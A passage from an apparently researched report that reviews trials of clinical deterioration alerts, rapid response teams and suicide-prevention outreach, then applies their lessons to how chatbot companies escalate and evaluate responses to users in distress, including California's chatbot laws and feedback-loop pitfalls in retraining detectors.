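Another remedy is to interrupt people only for the most serious alerts and display the rest quietly. *Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh et al., 2025) compared interruptive and quiet alerts in three neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where a model identified patients who might be at risk of suicide. The study randomly assigned each visit to either a pop-up that interrupted the doctor or a notice in the patient's record that did not. Doctors decided to assess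 the patient's risk in 42 per cent of visits with the pop-up (121 of 289) and 4 per cent with the notice alone (12 of 307).

Because the assignment was random, the pop-up must have caused most of that difference. A company that moves its alerts from pop-ups to a dashboard should therefore expect reviewers to ignore nearly all of them. The trial measured doctors' decisions to assess patients, so it can't show whether the pop-up prevented any suicide attempts. It also doesn't show how long doctors would keep responding if many other alerts interrupted them too.

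There is less evidence for other kinds of filtering. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reviews tiered drug alerts, a requirement that doctors explain why they override a serious alert, and software that learns which alerts a doctor ignores and stops showing them. Single-site studies have shown that each is feasible. The learning software is risky because it can't easily distinguish an alert the doctor was right to ignore from one the doctor ignored out of fatigue.

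#### Delays and repeats

Many alarms would never sound if the system waited briefly first. In one cardiac unit, Drew and colleagues counted 6,196 alarms for a change in the heart's electrical signal that can mean the heart is short of blood. The change counts as a sign of this only if it lasts a minute, so a one-minute delay would have eliminated the 91 per cent of alarms that were shorter. A delay is riskier for ventricular tachycardia. Waiting 30 seconds would have removed 156 of the 168 true alarms, but it would have delayed the other 12, which were for life-threatening events in which every second mattered.

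How long a chatbot waits before escalating can depend on who or what will respond. It should switch to a more capable model immediately, because an unnecessary switch does little harm. Before alerting a parent about an ambiguous message, it could wait for the user's next reply, which may show that the alarming sentence was a song lyric. If the user has stated a plan, the alert should not wait.

Pausing after an alarm can limit repeat alarms. About a quarter of the reminders that Ancker and colleagues studied were repeats for the same clinician about the same patient in the same year, and they suggest reducing these first. If a user sends ten worrying messages in an hour, a reviewer needs one case containing all ten. The system should still raise a new alert if the danger increases, for example when the user goes from expressing hopelessness to describing a plan.

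#### Adjusting the settings

Some false alarms come from a few people for whom the standard settings are wrong. One of the San Francisco patients had a permanently irregular heartbeat and set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody adjusted the monitor. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists makes a similar adjustment for misuse by giving approved professionals less restrictive biology safeguards. Such adjustments would be much harder to justify for distress. A novelist who writes about suicide may want fewer alerts but could also be suicidal, so changing how the system responds to the novelist's flags would be safer than switching off detection.

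#### A person who screens the alerts

An organisation can also give the screening to specialists, as the American health system Kaiser Permanente does with nurses who review hospital alerts remotely. This spares other staff the false alarms but concentrates them on the screeners. The screeners have some advantages over a ward nurse. They can compare many cases, and screening is their main job, whereas the students who matched their responses to the odds were also doing another demanding task.

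Screeners may still become careless when almost every flag is false. A company can test for this by adapting Anthropic's experiment and adding realistic test cases to the queue. If screeners catch 95 per cent of these in the first hour of a shift and 70 per cent in the sixth, the company needs shorter shifts or fewer flags. The test cases also raise the share of flags that are worth answering. The company must tell reviewers afterwards which cases were tests, and ensure that nobody contacts a parent or the police about an invented user.

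## What trials of escalation found

Australian hospitals introduced the first medical emergency teams in the early 1990s. Since then, researchers have learned much more about how well warning scores predict deterioration than about whether acting on them helps patients. Pospíšil and colleagues summarised 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies. The scores predicted death and deterioration fairly well, but their effect on patients was uncertain. One review found fewer unexpected deaths after hospitals adopted a score, though most of the studies behind that finding were not randomised.

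In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients, wards or hospitals get the new system, so the groups should otherwise be similar. A before-and-after study compares a hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed in the meantime can also affect the result. Randomised trials are rare in this field. Mann, Good and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, reviewed 46 publications on tools for general wards. Of these, 37 only tested predictions against past records, and one was a randomised trial.

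The medical research organisation Cochrane looked for studies of warning systems combined with response teams. Its review, *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital* (2021), found four randomised trials with 455,226 patients. The trials suggested that this combination made little or no difference to deaths, unplanned moves to intensive care or length of stay, but Cochrane rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

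It expressed more confidence in one result, which came from MERIT, the largest of the four trials. The odds ratio for a combined outcome of unexpected cardiac arrest, unplanned intensive care and death was 0.98 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.83 to 1.16), where a figure below 1 means fewer bad outcomes with the system. The interval runs from a 17 per cent reduction in the odds to a 16 per cent increase, so even this result doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

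### MERIT

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to continue as before. Staff in the first group were supposed to call the team when a patient met set criteria. The researchers collected data for two months, spent four months preparing staff, and then compared the two groups for six months while the teams operated.

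Hospitals with a team made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in hospitals without one. The call rate is a process measure, which counts what the system did. The trial found no clear difference in what happened to patients, which is the outcome measure. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care and unexpected deaths was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with a team and 5.86 without one, a gap that chance could easily produce.

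The most likely explanation is that staff seldom called the medical emergency team. They had called it for only 30 per cent of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. If a prompt call prevented a third of bad outcomes, calling for 30 per cent of patients would prevent only 10 per cent of those outcomes. That is close to the 9 per cent difference in MERIT and too small for a trial of 23 hospitals to detect reliably. The commentary *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes* also suggests that the trial may have been too small, and that more sensitive criteria or more frequent checks might have found more patients who could benefit.

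Other hospitals have used their teams much more. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital where staff made 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, after a year of preparation. Long-term mortality among these patients was lower after the hospital introduced its team. But the study was not randomised, and surgical patients at one hospital are not comparable with all admissions at 23 hospitals.

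#### The hospitals without a team

MERIT also shows that before-and-after comparisons can be misleading. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009) reports the results for each hospital. The table gives the averages across hospitals, in events per 1,000 admissions.

| | First two months | Final six months | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
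| Combined outcome, hospitals with a team | 6.58 | 5.31 | −19% |
| Combined outcome, hospitals without | 7.08 | 5.86 | −17% |
| Unexpected deaths, hospitals with a team | 1.65 | 1.06 | −36% |
| Unexpected deaths, hospitals without | 1.61 | 1.18 | −27% |

Unexpected deaths fell by more than a third in the 12 hospitals with a team, and by most of that amount in the hospitals that changed nothing. Studying only the 12 hospitals would have made the team look responsible for the whole fall. The fall in both groups could be due to chance, the season or some wider improvement in care, and the trial can't show which.

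Chen and colleagues, who included several of the MERIT investigators, argue that the teams may have helped most where care was worst. Among hospitals that introduced a team, those with higher event rates at the start saw larger falls by the end, by a further 0.59 events per 1,000 admissions for each additional event per 1,000 at the start. One hospital's rate fell from 15.4 to 5.9.

This is weak evidence, because a hospital that has an unusually bad two months will tend to do better over the next six months whatever it does (regression to the mean). For cardiac arrests, the hospitals without a team showed the same pattern. When Chen and colleagues divided the hospitals into those with higher and lower initial rates, they found no significant benefit from the teams in either half.

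### Changing who gets the alert

MERIT relied on staff to notice that a patient met the criteria and then decide to call. Two later trials at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis used software to identify patients who met criteria. The alerts went to ward nurses in one trial and to the rapid response team in the other.

*A trial of a real‐time Alert for clinical deterioration* (Bailey et al., 2013) randomly divided eight wards into two equal groups in 2011. Software calculated each patient's risk from 36 kinds of data, such as breathing rate and blood pressure. On four wards, it sent alerts to the pager of the charge nurse, who supervises the shift. The nurse was supposed to assess the patient and phone the doctor, or call the rapid response team if the patient already looked seriously ill. On the other four wards, the software recorded the alerts without showing them to anyone.

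The software was good at finding sick patients. Of the 2,353 who triggered an alert, 10.4 per cent died, compared with 1.2 per cent of the other 17,678. Half of the alerts for patients who later went to intensive care came at least 25.5 hours before the move. But patients did no better on the wards where nurses received the alerts.

Bailey and colleagues never checked whether the nurses made the calls, or whether any call changed treatment. They suspect that the trial failed because it depended on those calls and did not link the alert to a particular treatment.

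Kollef and colleagues (2014), in *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, sent the alerts straight to a rapid response nurse, who had no other duties and was expected to respond within 20 minutes. The researchers randomised individual patients by having a computer decide, when a patient triggered an alert, whether the nurse would see it.

| | Ward nurse: alert sent | Ward nurse: alert hidden | Response team: alert sent | Response team: alert hidden |
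|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 1,194 | 1,159 | 286 | 285 |
| Moved to intensive care | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Died in hospital | 10.6% | 10.1% | 7.3% | 7.7% |

The response team changed some of the care. Its nurse called the patient's own doctor in 29 per cent of cases where the alert was sent, compared with 20 per cent where it was hidden. More patients had their blood oxygen monitored, and fewer received new antibiotics (32 against 42 per cent), a difference the researchers could not explain. Patients whose alert reached the team stayed in hospital for an average of 8.4 days instead of 9.4, but there was no clear effect on deaths or intensive care.

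Ward staff could call the response team for patients in either group, so the trial compared the team with alerts to the same team without them. Staff had already become much more willing to call, with calls from these wards rising from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012. By the time of the trial, they may have been finding many of the patients the alerts were meant to identify.

The trial was also small, with fewer than 300 patients in each group. Kollef and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in intensive care transfers from 20 to 12 per cent, which would have been a very large effect. If the alerts prevented 15 per cent of deaths, a trial would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

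Intensive care transfer was also a poor choice of main outcome, as Kollef and colleagues acknowledge. A transfer can mean that a patient got worse, or that the team acted in time for a patient who needed closer care. A chatbot company that counts referrals to crisis services has the same problem, because referrals can rise when users are in more danger or when the system is working well.

#### Two other randomised trials

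*The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* describes a smaller trial by Priestley and colleagues, in which nurses ran an outreach service around the clock. They educated and supported ward staff and gave practical help, and fewer patients died in hospital. Teaching ward staff may prevent some emergencies, but the trial didn't separate this effect from that of responding to emergencies.

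In the other trial, by Haegdorens and colleagues, the rate of unexpected deaths was 0.70 per 1,000 admissions with a response system and 1.50 without. Silva, Moroço and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical impact of implementing a rapid-response team*, give the odds ratio as 0.82, a smaller reduction than those rates suggest, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.95. So few patients died unexpectedly that the result is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm.

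### Two large trials with fewer deaths

The best evidence that escalation can save lives comes from two trials published in 2025, each with about 60,000 patients.

#### Sepsis screening in Saudi Arabia

The SCREEN trial tested automatic sepsis alerts in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals. Arabi and colleagues published it as *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards*, and Critical Care Reviews gives the background. The trial used a stepped-wedge design: the software first recorded alerts in every ward without displaying them, and the wards then began displaying them in random order.

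When staff could see the alerts, patients were 15 per cent less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (adjusted relative risk 0.85, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). Staff also ordered more intravenous fluids and more tests for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. The alerts therefore seem to have changed treatment, which the St. Louis researchers could not show for their ward nurses.

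Staff called the resuscitation team more often when the alerts were visible, so not every outcome improved. The trial also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which is a problem for a stepped-wedge design because more wards have the new system in later months than in earlier ones. Arabi and colleagues adjusted for time, but no adjustment can fully remove the effects of a pandemic.

The alerts used quick SOFA, a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. In the reviews that Pospíšil and colleagues collected, it identified only 41 per cent of the patients who died within about a month. The software in St. Louis identified 54 per cent of the patients who died in hospital, with a similar rate of false alarms. The patient groups differed, so these figures allow only a rough comparison, but using a crude score evidently did not prevent the alerts from succeeding. Doctors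 have well-established treatments for sepsis, but a warning that a patient may get worse does not tell them what to do.

#### Nurses' concern as a signal

CONCERN is a warning system based on nurses' behavior. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on them more often and at unusual times. The software uses these patterns to update a risk score every hour, which the whole care team can see, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The published trial plan, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed deaths, cardiac arrests, length of stay, unplanned intensive care and readmissions among the outcomes the system was meant to reduce.

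Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to use CONCERN or not. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55 per cent of patients died in hospital on units with the system, compared with 0.95 per cent on the others, or one fewer death per 250 admissions. AMIA, an American medical informatics association, reports that the risk of death was 35.6 per cent lower with the system and the risk of sepsis 7.5 per cent lower. The reduction in deaths calculated from the raw figures is somewhat larger, at 42 per cent.

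AMIA announced a reduction of more than half a day in the average hospital stay. The researchers later corrected their length-of-stay result to a reduction of about 4 per cent.

Deaths fell with CONCERN, but unplanned moves to intensive care became more common. Counting those moves as failures, as MERIT's combined outcome did, could have made the system look harmful.

CONCERN may work differently from the other systems. If its score rises because a nurse is already worried, the software is alerting doctors to a risk the nurse has noticed, rather than detecting one that everybody missed. This would address a problem identified by the Australian study of why staff don't call for help, in which most staff were concerned about their patient but did not call. The explanation is still conjecture, because the trial compared the whole system with ordinary care and did not test why it worked.

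#### Why the pooled results look worse

The largest recent review of randomised trials nevertheless found no clear benefit. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 trials and compares three kinds of monitoring with ordinary care. The table shows odds ratios with 95 per cent credible intervals.

| | Death | Unplanned intensive care |
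|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules or scores | 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30) | 1.20 (0.56 to 2.59) |
| Predictive models | 1.22 (0.61 to 2.31) | 0.95 (0.58 to 1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36 to 1.29) | 0.70 (0.37 to 1.28) |

These intervals are so wide that each kind of monitoring could have a large benefit or do serious harm. Yin and colleagues rated their confidence in every comparison as very low.

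The figures for deaths exclude SCREEN, which counted deaths over 90 days, longer than the review's limit of 30, and CONCERN, which included patients in intensive care. The other six trials had 13,716 observations in total, fewer than a quarter of the number in either SCREEN or CONCERN. When the researchers added SCREEN in a separate analysis, the odds ratio for rule-based systems became 0.86, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.41. This interval is much wider than SCREEN's own because the calculation estimates how well rule-based systems work as a class and allows different systems to have different effects. Because the systems differ so much, one good result is weak evidence about the class.

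The CoMET trial, which was part of the main analysis, displayed risk scores for some beds but not others. Clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into the beds with the display, so the two groups stopped being comparable. A company would create the same problem if it let staff override the random assignment of users to a stronger responder.

### Before-and-after evidence

Studies without random assignment have mostly reported larger benefits. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care* describes two early examples. In one, unexpected deaths fell from 3.77 to 2.05 per 1,000 admissions after a hospital introduced an emergency team. In the other, cardiac arrests fell by 65 per cent and deaths in hospital by a quarter. These results came before MERIT and help explain why hospitals widely adopted such teams before a large trial had tested them.

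Silva and colleagues studied two wards in Ribeirão Preto, Brazil, that introduced a rapid response team, which came when a patient's warning score reached 4. The death rate fell from 7.78 to 6.47 per cent, equivalent to about 91 fewer deaths among the 6,944 patients treated after the change.

The team's records allow a rough check on that figure. The score triggered an alert, by reaching 4, 1,749 times. Doctors filled in the form for only 791 of these alerts and recorded a life-threatening condition in 203. If such conditions were equally common in the undocumented alerts, there were about 450 cases in all. For the figure to be right, the team would have had to prevent a death in one in five of these cases. That is possible, but it is a lot to attribute to the team when MERIT's hospitals without one also improved.

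A national programme in the Netherlands reported smaller gains. After 12 hospitals introduced response teams triggered by a score, deaths fell from 20.4 to 17.7 per 1,000 admissions. The odds of a combined outcome like MERIT's fell by 15 per cent (odds ratio 0.85, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.99). Cochrane appears to have included the same result, and it rated the evidence as low-certainty.

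#### Kaiser Permanente

The strongest non-randomised study comes from Kaiser Permanente in California. The health system's software estimates the risk that a ward patient will die or need intensive care. Remote nurses screen its alerts and, when one seems justified, contact a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and works with the doctor on a plan.

Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied the system as Kaiser introduced it to 21 hospitals, one group at a time. They compared patients who triggered an alert where the system was running with patients who would have triggered an alert where it was not yet running. Because the analysis included hospitals with and without the system at the same time, a general improvement in care is less likely to explain the result than in a before-and-after study.

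After adjustment, patients with alerts were 16 per cent less likely to die within 30 days (relative risk 0.84, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Mann and colleagues report three deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients, as well as fewer admissions to intensive care and shorter stays. However, Kaiser did not randomise the order of the hospitals. The study also tested the software, the remote nurses and the local response together, so the additional nurses may have contributed as much to the result as the predictions did.

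#### Recent studies of AI alerts

In July 2026 RWJBarnabas, a health system in New Jersey, reported similar results from automatic alerts to rapid response teams in 11 hospitals. Mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 per cent (Perry, 2026, *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*). The odds of death fell by 24 per cent before adjustment for risk and by 18 per cent after it. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore came from differences between the patients, and there may be other differences that the researchers did not measure.

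The software was the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicted deterioration less well than the simple NEWS score in the Yale study. If the New Jersey result is real, a mediocre detector that directly alerts a response team may do more good than a better one whose alerts prompt no response.

In a study of 2,740 patients at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, researchers showed alerts to the care teams of one group and hid them from the teams of the other. HospiMedica's *AI-Generated Real-Time Alerts for Declining Health Speeds Up Treatment* reports that patients whose teams saw the alerts were 43 per cent more likely to receive escalated care and significantly less likely to die. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

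The most impressive results come from TREWS, a sepsis alert system that clinicians at five Johns Hopkins sites used in more than 760,000 patient encounters. About 17,000 of those patients developed sepsis. Scientific American reports earlier diagnosis and lower mortality, but the mortality study compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was confirmed later or not at all. Clinicians may be slower to confirm an alert when the ward is busy or the case is confusing, and those patients might do worse with or without an alert.

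*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a stepped-wedge trial planned across several Korean hospitals. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a medical AI company, but the trial will randomize the order in which groups start using the system, which should give stronger evidence than another before-and-after study.

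### An alert that may have done harm

Alerts can also leave patients worse off. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson et al., 2021) reports a randomized trial of 6,030 patients whose kidneys had suddenly begun to fail. For half of them, a pop-up told the doctor about the injury and offered a set of standard orders. The other patients' doctors received no alert.

Across the six hospitals, the alert made almost no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3 per cent of patients with an alert had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9 per cent of those without one. But in the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 per cent of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6 per cent of those without one.

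These two hospitals had only 765 of the patients, and comparing several subgroups will sometimes produce a large difference by chance. Even so, the gap was wide enough to take seriously. The trial did not establish its cause, which remains unknown. Acute kidney injury has many causes and no single treatment, so an alert might prompt a doctor to give fluids to a patient who should not have them, or to stop a drug the patient needs. In that case, the harm would have come from the doctor's response to a correct alert.

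A distress detector can have the same weakness. Even when its flag is correct, a responder with no clearly helpful option may choose a bad one under pressure to act.

### Trials with people at risk of suicide

Patients in the hospital trials were already in the building, with a doctor a few minutes away. The trial closest to the situation of a chatbot user in distress offered help to people at home (Simon and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training vs Usual Care on Self-harm*). The researchers randomly assigned 18,882 patients at four American health systems to three groups. All of them had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm on a routine depression questionnaire.

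The first group was offered care management. A clinician would contact them regularly through the health system's messaging service, ask about suicidal thoughts and help them get suitable treatment. The second group was offered an online course that taught four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment originally developed for chronically suicidal people. A coach sent reminders and encouragement. The third group continued with their usual care and was offered neither program.

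The researchers then used medical and death records to count self-harm over the next 18 months, including deaths.

| | Care management | Skills course | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took up the offer | 31% | 39% | no offer |
| People who harmed themselves | 172 | 206 | 162 |
| Hazard ratio against usual care (97.5% interval) | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) | |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, and a ratio above 1 means that they occurred faster in the group that received the offer. Care management made no clear difference. People offered the skills course were significantly more likely to harm themselves than those who received no offer.

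Low take-up could explain the first result. If care management prevented a fifth of self-harm among the 31 per cent who used it, offering it would prevent only about 6 per cent in the whole group, which is within the interval. The result for the skills course is harder to explain. Some people might have taken a brief online course instead of fuller treatment, or felt dismissed by it, but these are guesses. The result could also be due to chance, since the lower end of the interval is close to 1.

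The offers came through a messaging system to people who had not asked for additional help at that moment. Someone who types a suicidal message to a chatbot is already in a conversation and can get a better reply without accepting an offer, but they would have to accept a referral to another service. The trial is therefore more relevant to referrals than to model switches. It is also a good reason not to assume that a well-meant, low-intensity offer is harmless.

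#### A better referral

In *Randomized controlled trial of an online machine learning-driven risk assessment and intervention platform*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested a way to get more people to accept referrals to crisis services. The trial took place on Koko, an app where people supported one another by exchanging messages. When a classifier judged that a post showed a crisis, the app gave the user a list of crisis services and asked how likely they were to use one. Only 22 per cent said they were very likely to. Reluctant users most often said that they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

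The app also asked a randomly chosen group what was discouraging them from using a crisis service and responded to that worry, for example by explaining what happens when somebody contacts a crisis line. Several hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had used a crisis service. People who had received the additional messages were 23 per cent more likely to report that they had.

This is the closest thing to a trial of a chatbot's safety response. An automatic detector identified the users, an automatic responder replied within the conversation, and the improvement cost almost nothing. Both groups had the same detector, so the difference between them came from the response.

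However, only 41 per cent of participants answered the follow-up question, and those who had ignored the advice or were in a worse state may have been less likely to answer. The study also relied on self-reports. Using a crisis service is a process measure, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone was safer. A process measure can rise without a clear effect on patients, as it did in MERIT, which nearly tripled the number of emergency calls.

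No published trial appears to have randomly assigned general chatbot users to escalation or no escalation and then measured self-harm. The simulated tests measured only the chatbots' replies.

### What the more successful systems had in common

The table compares the main studies. The first seven concern hospital patients, and the last two concern people who might harm themselves.

| Study | Randomised | Who received the alert or offer | What they could do | Result |
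|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERIT | Yes | Emergency team, if staff called it | Assess and treat at once | No clear difference |
| St. Louis, 2011 | Yes | Ward's charge nurse | Examine the patient, telephone a doctor | No clear difference |
| St. Louis, 2013 | Yes | Rapid response nurse | Assess, start some treatment, call a doctor | Shorter stay, no clear effect on deaths |
| Kidney injury alerts | Yes | Treating doctor | Change drugs, fluids or tests | No benefit overall, more deaths at two hospitals |
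| SCREEN | Yes | Ward nurses and doctors | Test and treat for sepsis | Fewer deaths |
| CONCERN | Yes | The patient's whole care team | Whatever they judged right | Fewer deaths |
| Kaiser Permanente | No | Remote nurses, then a response nurse | Dismiss the alert, or assess and agree a plan | Fewer deaths |
| Care management and skills course | Yes | The patient | Accept or ignore an offer | No benefit, more self-harm with the course |
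| Koko | Yes | The user | Contact a crisis service | More reported use of crisis services |

Results differed even when alerts went to the same kind of recipient. Alerts to a rapid response nurse were associated with fewer deaths at Kaiser, as were alerts to ward staff in Saudi Arabia, but neither approach was associated with fewer deaths in St. Louis. Kaiser's remote nurses may have made the difference by removing false alarms before they reached the hospital, but no trial has tested the same alerts with and without remote nurses.

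Earlier warning was not enough either. Half of the St. Louis alerts for patients who later went to intensive care came more than a day before the transfer. When Kaiser tested its software on past records, about half of the alerts came within 12 hours of the emergency. A very early alert may be harder to act on, because the patient still looks well and the doctor has no reason to change the treatment. For a chatbot, this would favour a mild response, such as a gentle question, to an early sign, since there may be nothing yet for a parent or the police to do.

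Differences in what recipients could do about an alert fit the results better. Staff who received sepsis alerts had a known treatment to give, and Kaiser's nurses had a set procedure to follow. The charge nurses in St. Louis could mostly just pass the message on, and the doctors who received kidney alerts had no specific remedy. Yin and colleagues similarly argue that an accurate model will fail if it changes no decisions, if nobody is clearly responsible for acting, or if staff already know about the danger. But such a pattern is easy to find after seeing the results, and CONCERN doesn't fit it well. Its score showed staff that a patient was at risk without prescribing what to do, yet it was associated with one of the largest reductions in deaths.

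The number of patients is a simpler explanation for much of the disagreement. The two alert trials that found fewer deaths had about 60,000 patients each, while the St. Louis trial with the response team had 571, too few to detect a 15 per cent reduction in deaths like the one in SCREEN. A reduction of that size would also fall just inside the margin of uncertainty for MERIT's combined outcome. The St. Louis team may therefore have reduced deaths as much as the alerts did in SCREEN's Saudi wards.

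To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need trials that keep the detector the same and randomly vary the response. The Vanderbilt trial of pop-ups and quiet notices and the trial on Koko both did this. In both trials, the design of the response changed what people did, but neither trial can show whether it prevented any self-harm.

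## Testing escalation in an AI system

A chatbot company could randomize the response more easily than a hospital can, because its software assigns each flagged user a responder. But so far, companies have mostly published process measures.

### What the published figures count

Areias and colleagues graded replies to simulated patients, and OpenAI scored replies in simulated high-risk conversations. *Beyond Simulations* audited real conversations to see whether crisis resources appeared.

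Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has a bottle of pills in front of him. The chatbot asks about his plan, gives him a crisis number and urges him to call his sister. He then closes the app. All three methods would probably count this as a success, whether he went on to call his sister or take the pills.

Process measures are more useful for rejecting a responder than for proving that one works. If a responder misses half of all clear emergencies, a company can reject it without running a trial.

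### California's count of referrals

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, they must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The law's text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), limits the report to the number of crisis referrals issued in the previous calendar year and a description of the operator's protocols.

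The number of referrals a company reports will be hard to interpret. If it reports 40,000 one year and 60,000 the next, it may have gained users, lowered its threshold or shown the same people the notice more often, or its users may have been in more danger. A company whose detector misses half of all cases will report fewer referrals than an identical company with a better detector, so it may look safer.

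According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required reports on how often suicidal ideation came up and whether the user or the chatbot raised it, as well as regular third-party audits. The final law includes neither requirement. Even those counts would not have shown what happened to people after the conversations.

A second law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), leaves the reporting duty unchanged. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Most of its new duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply to operators that let children use their chatbots. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps.

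If an operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to themselves, the operator will have to alert the child's parents, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law's full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets the operator instead give the child a direct connection to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent.

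Adam's Law also requires independent audits, the first generally by 1 January 2029. The auditor must document the tests an operator used to check whether its safeguards work. Such tests are more useful than a count of referrals, but the law doesn't require them to measure harm to users, so simulated conversations might be enough. The public will see only a high-level summary, and companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032.

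Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all 12 laws require operators to detect suicidal expressions and refer users to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation procedures for repeated or severe signs of crisis. Any trial has to meet these minimum requirements, but they don't establish whether the required responses work.

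### Flagged users do worse anyway

A company that uses its own records to test whether escalation reduces self-harm may start by comparing flagged users with everyone else. Suppose that 2 per cent of flagged users would harm themselves within 90 days without escalation, and that escalation reduces this to 1.6 per cent. Among other users, the figure is 0.1 per cent. The company will find that escalated users harmed themselves 16 times as often as other users, even though escalation prevented a fifth of the self-harm that would otherwise have occurred among them.

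The bias can also make escalation look better than it is. If people who accept a referral do better than those who refuse, the reason may be that they were already more willing to seek help. Comparing the same people before and after a flag is subject to regression to the mean. A detector tends to flag people at their worst moments, so they would tend to improve even without escalation.

Adjusting for the detector's score removes only part of the bias. If human reviewers escalate the most worrying conversations, they respond to details that the score may not capture, so two users with the same score can differ in the way that led a reviewer to choose one of them.

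### Successful escalation makes the detector look wrong

A company can also wrongly conclude that its detector is bad when the response to flagged users works. In a hypothetical case, a detector flags 10,000 of a million users. Without help, 200 of the flagged users and 100 of the unflagged users would harm themselves.

| | No escalation | Escalation prevents half | Escalation prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
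| Flagged users who harm themselves | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Other users who harm themselves | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 67% | 50% | 17% |

The detector is equally good in all three columns. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) described this problem in medical prediction, where a model appears to degrade faster when it and the treatment it triggers are more effective.

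Retraining on these outcomes can make a model stop flagging users who need help. Suppose that 4 per cent of users who mention giving away their possessions would harm themselves without help, and escalation reduces this to 1 per cent. A model trained on the new records will estimate the risk for these users at 1 per cent. If the threshold for escalation is 2 per cent, the model will stop flagging them, and the rate of self-harm will return to 4 per cent. The next version may learn to flag them again, but only after people have come to harm.

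van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out what a change in accuracy means in a simplified case. Doctors start by treating everybody the same way, then use a model to treat only high-risk patients. Accuracy here is the probability that a patient who has the bad outcome scored higher than one who doesn't. If the doctors previously treated nobody, a fall in accuracy means that the model helped patients, and a rise means that it harmed them. If they previously treated everybody, the reverse is true.

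Both cases could arise with a chatbot. If a company adds a human reviewer for flagged users, a fall in accuracy is a good sign. If it stops showing a crisis banner to every user and shows it only to flagged users, a fall is worrying, because some of the people who lost the banner may have needed it. Accuracy can also fall because users or their language change, so a fall doesn't prove that escalation worked.

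The same paper proves that a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions, because acting on its predictions has not changed outcomes. If a company advertises that its model's predictions of later self-harm have stayed calibrated since deployment, its response to those predictions may therefore have no effect.

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant, whose chance of survival a model puts at 9 per cent. Doctors reserve an artificial lung machine for patients with at least a 10 per cent chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. Retraining the model on such deaths makes it predict even lower survival for similar patients. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it stopped offering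 counsellors to users it expected not to respond.

Lenert and colleagues recommend including the treatment in the model and warn that refitting is not always the right response. For a chatbot, this means recording who received which response and estimating what the risk would have been without that response. Training on clinicians' labels instead of later outcomes avoids much of the problem, as long as the clinicians stop reading at the flag. If they read on and see the responder calm the user, they may label a dangerous conversation as safe.

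### Designs that could give an answer

#### Random assignment between two responders

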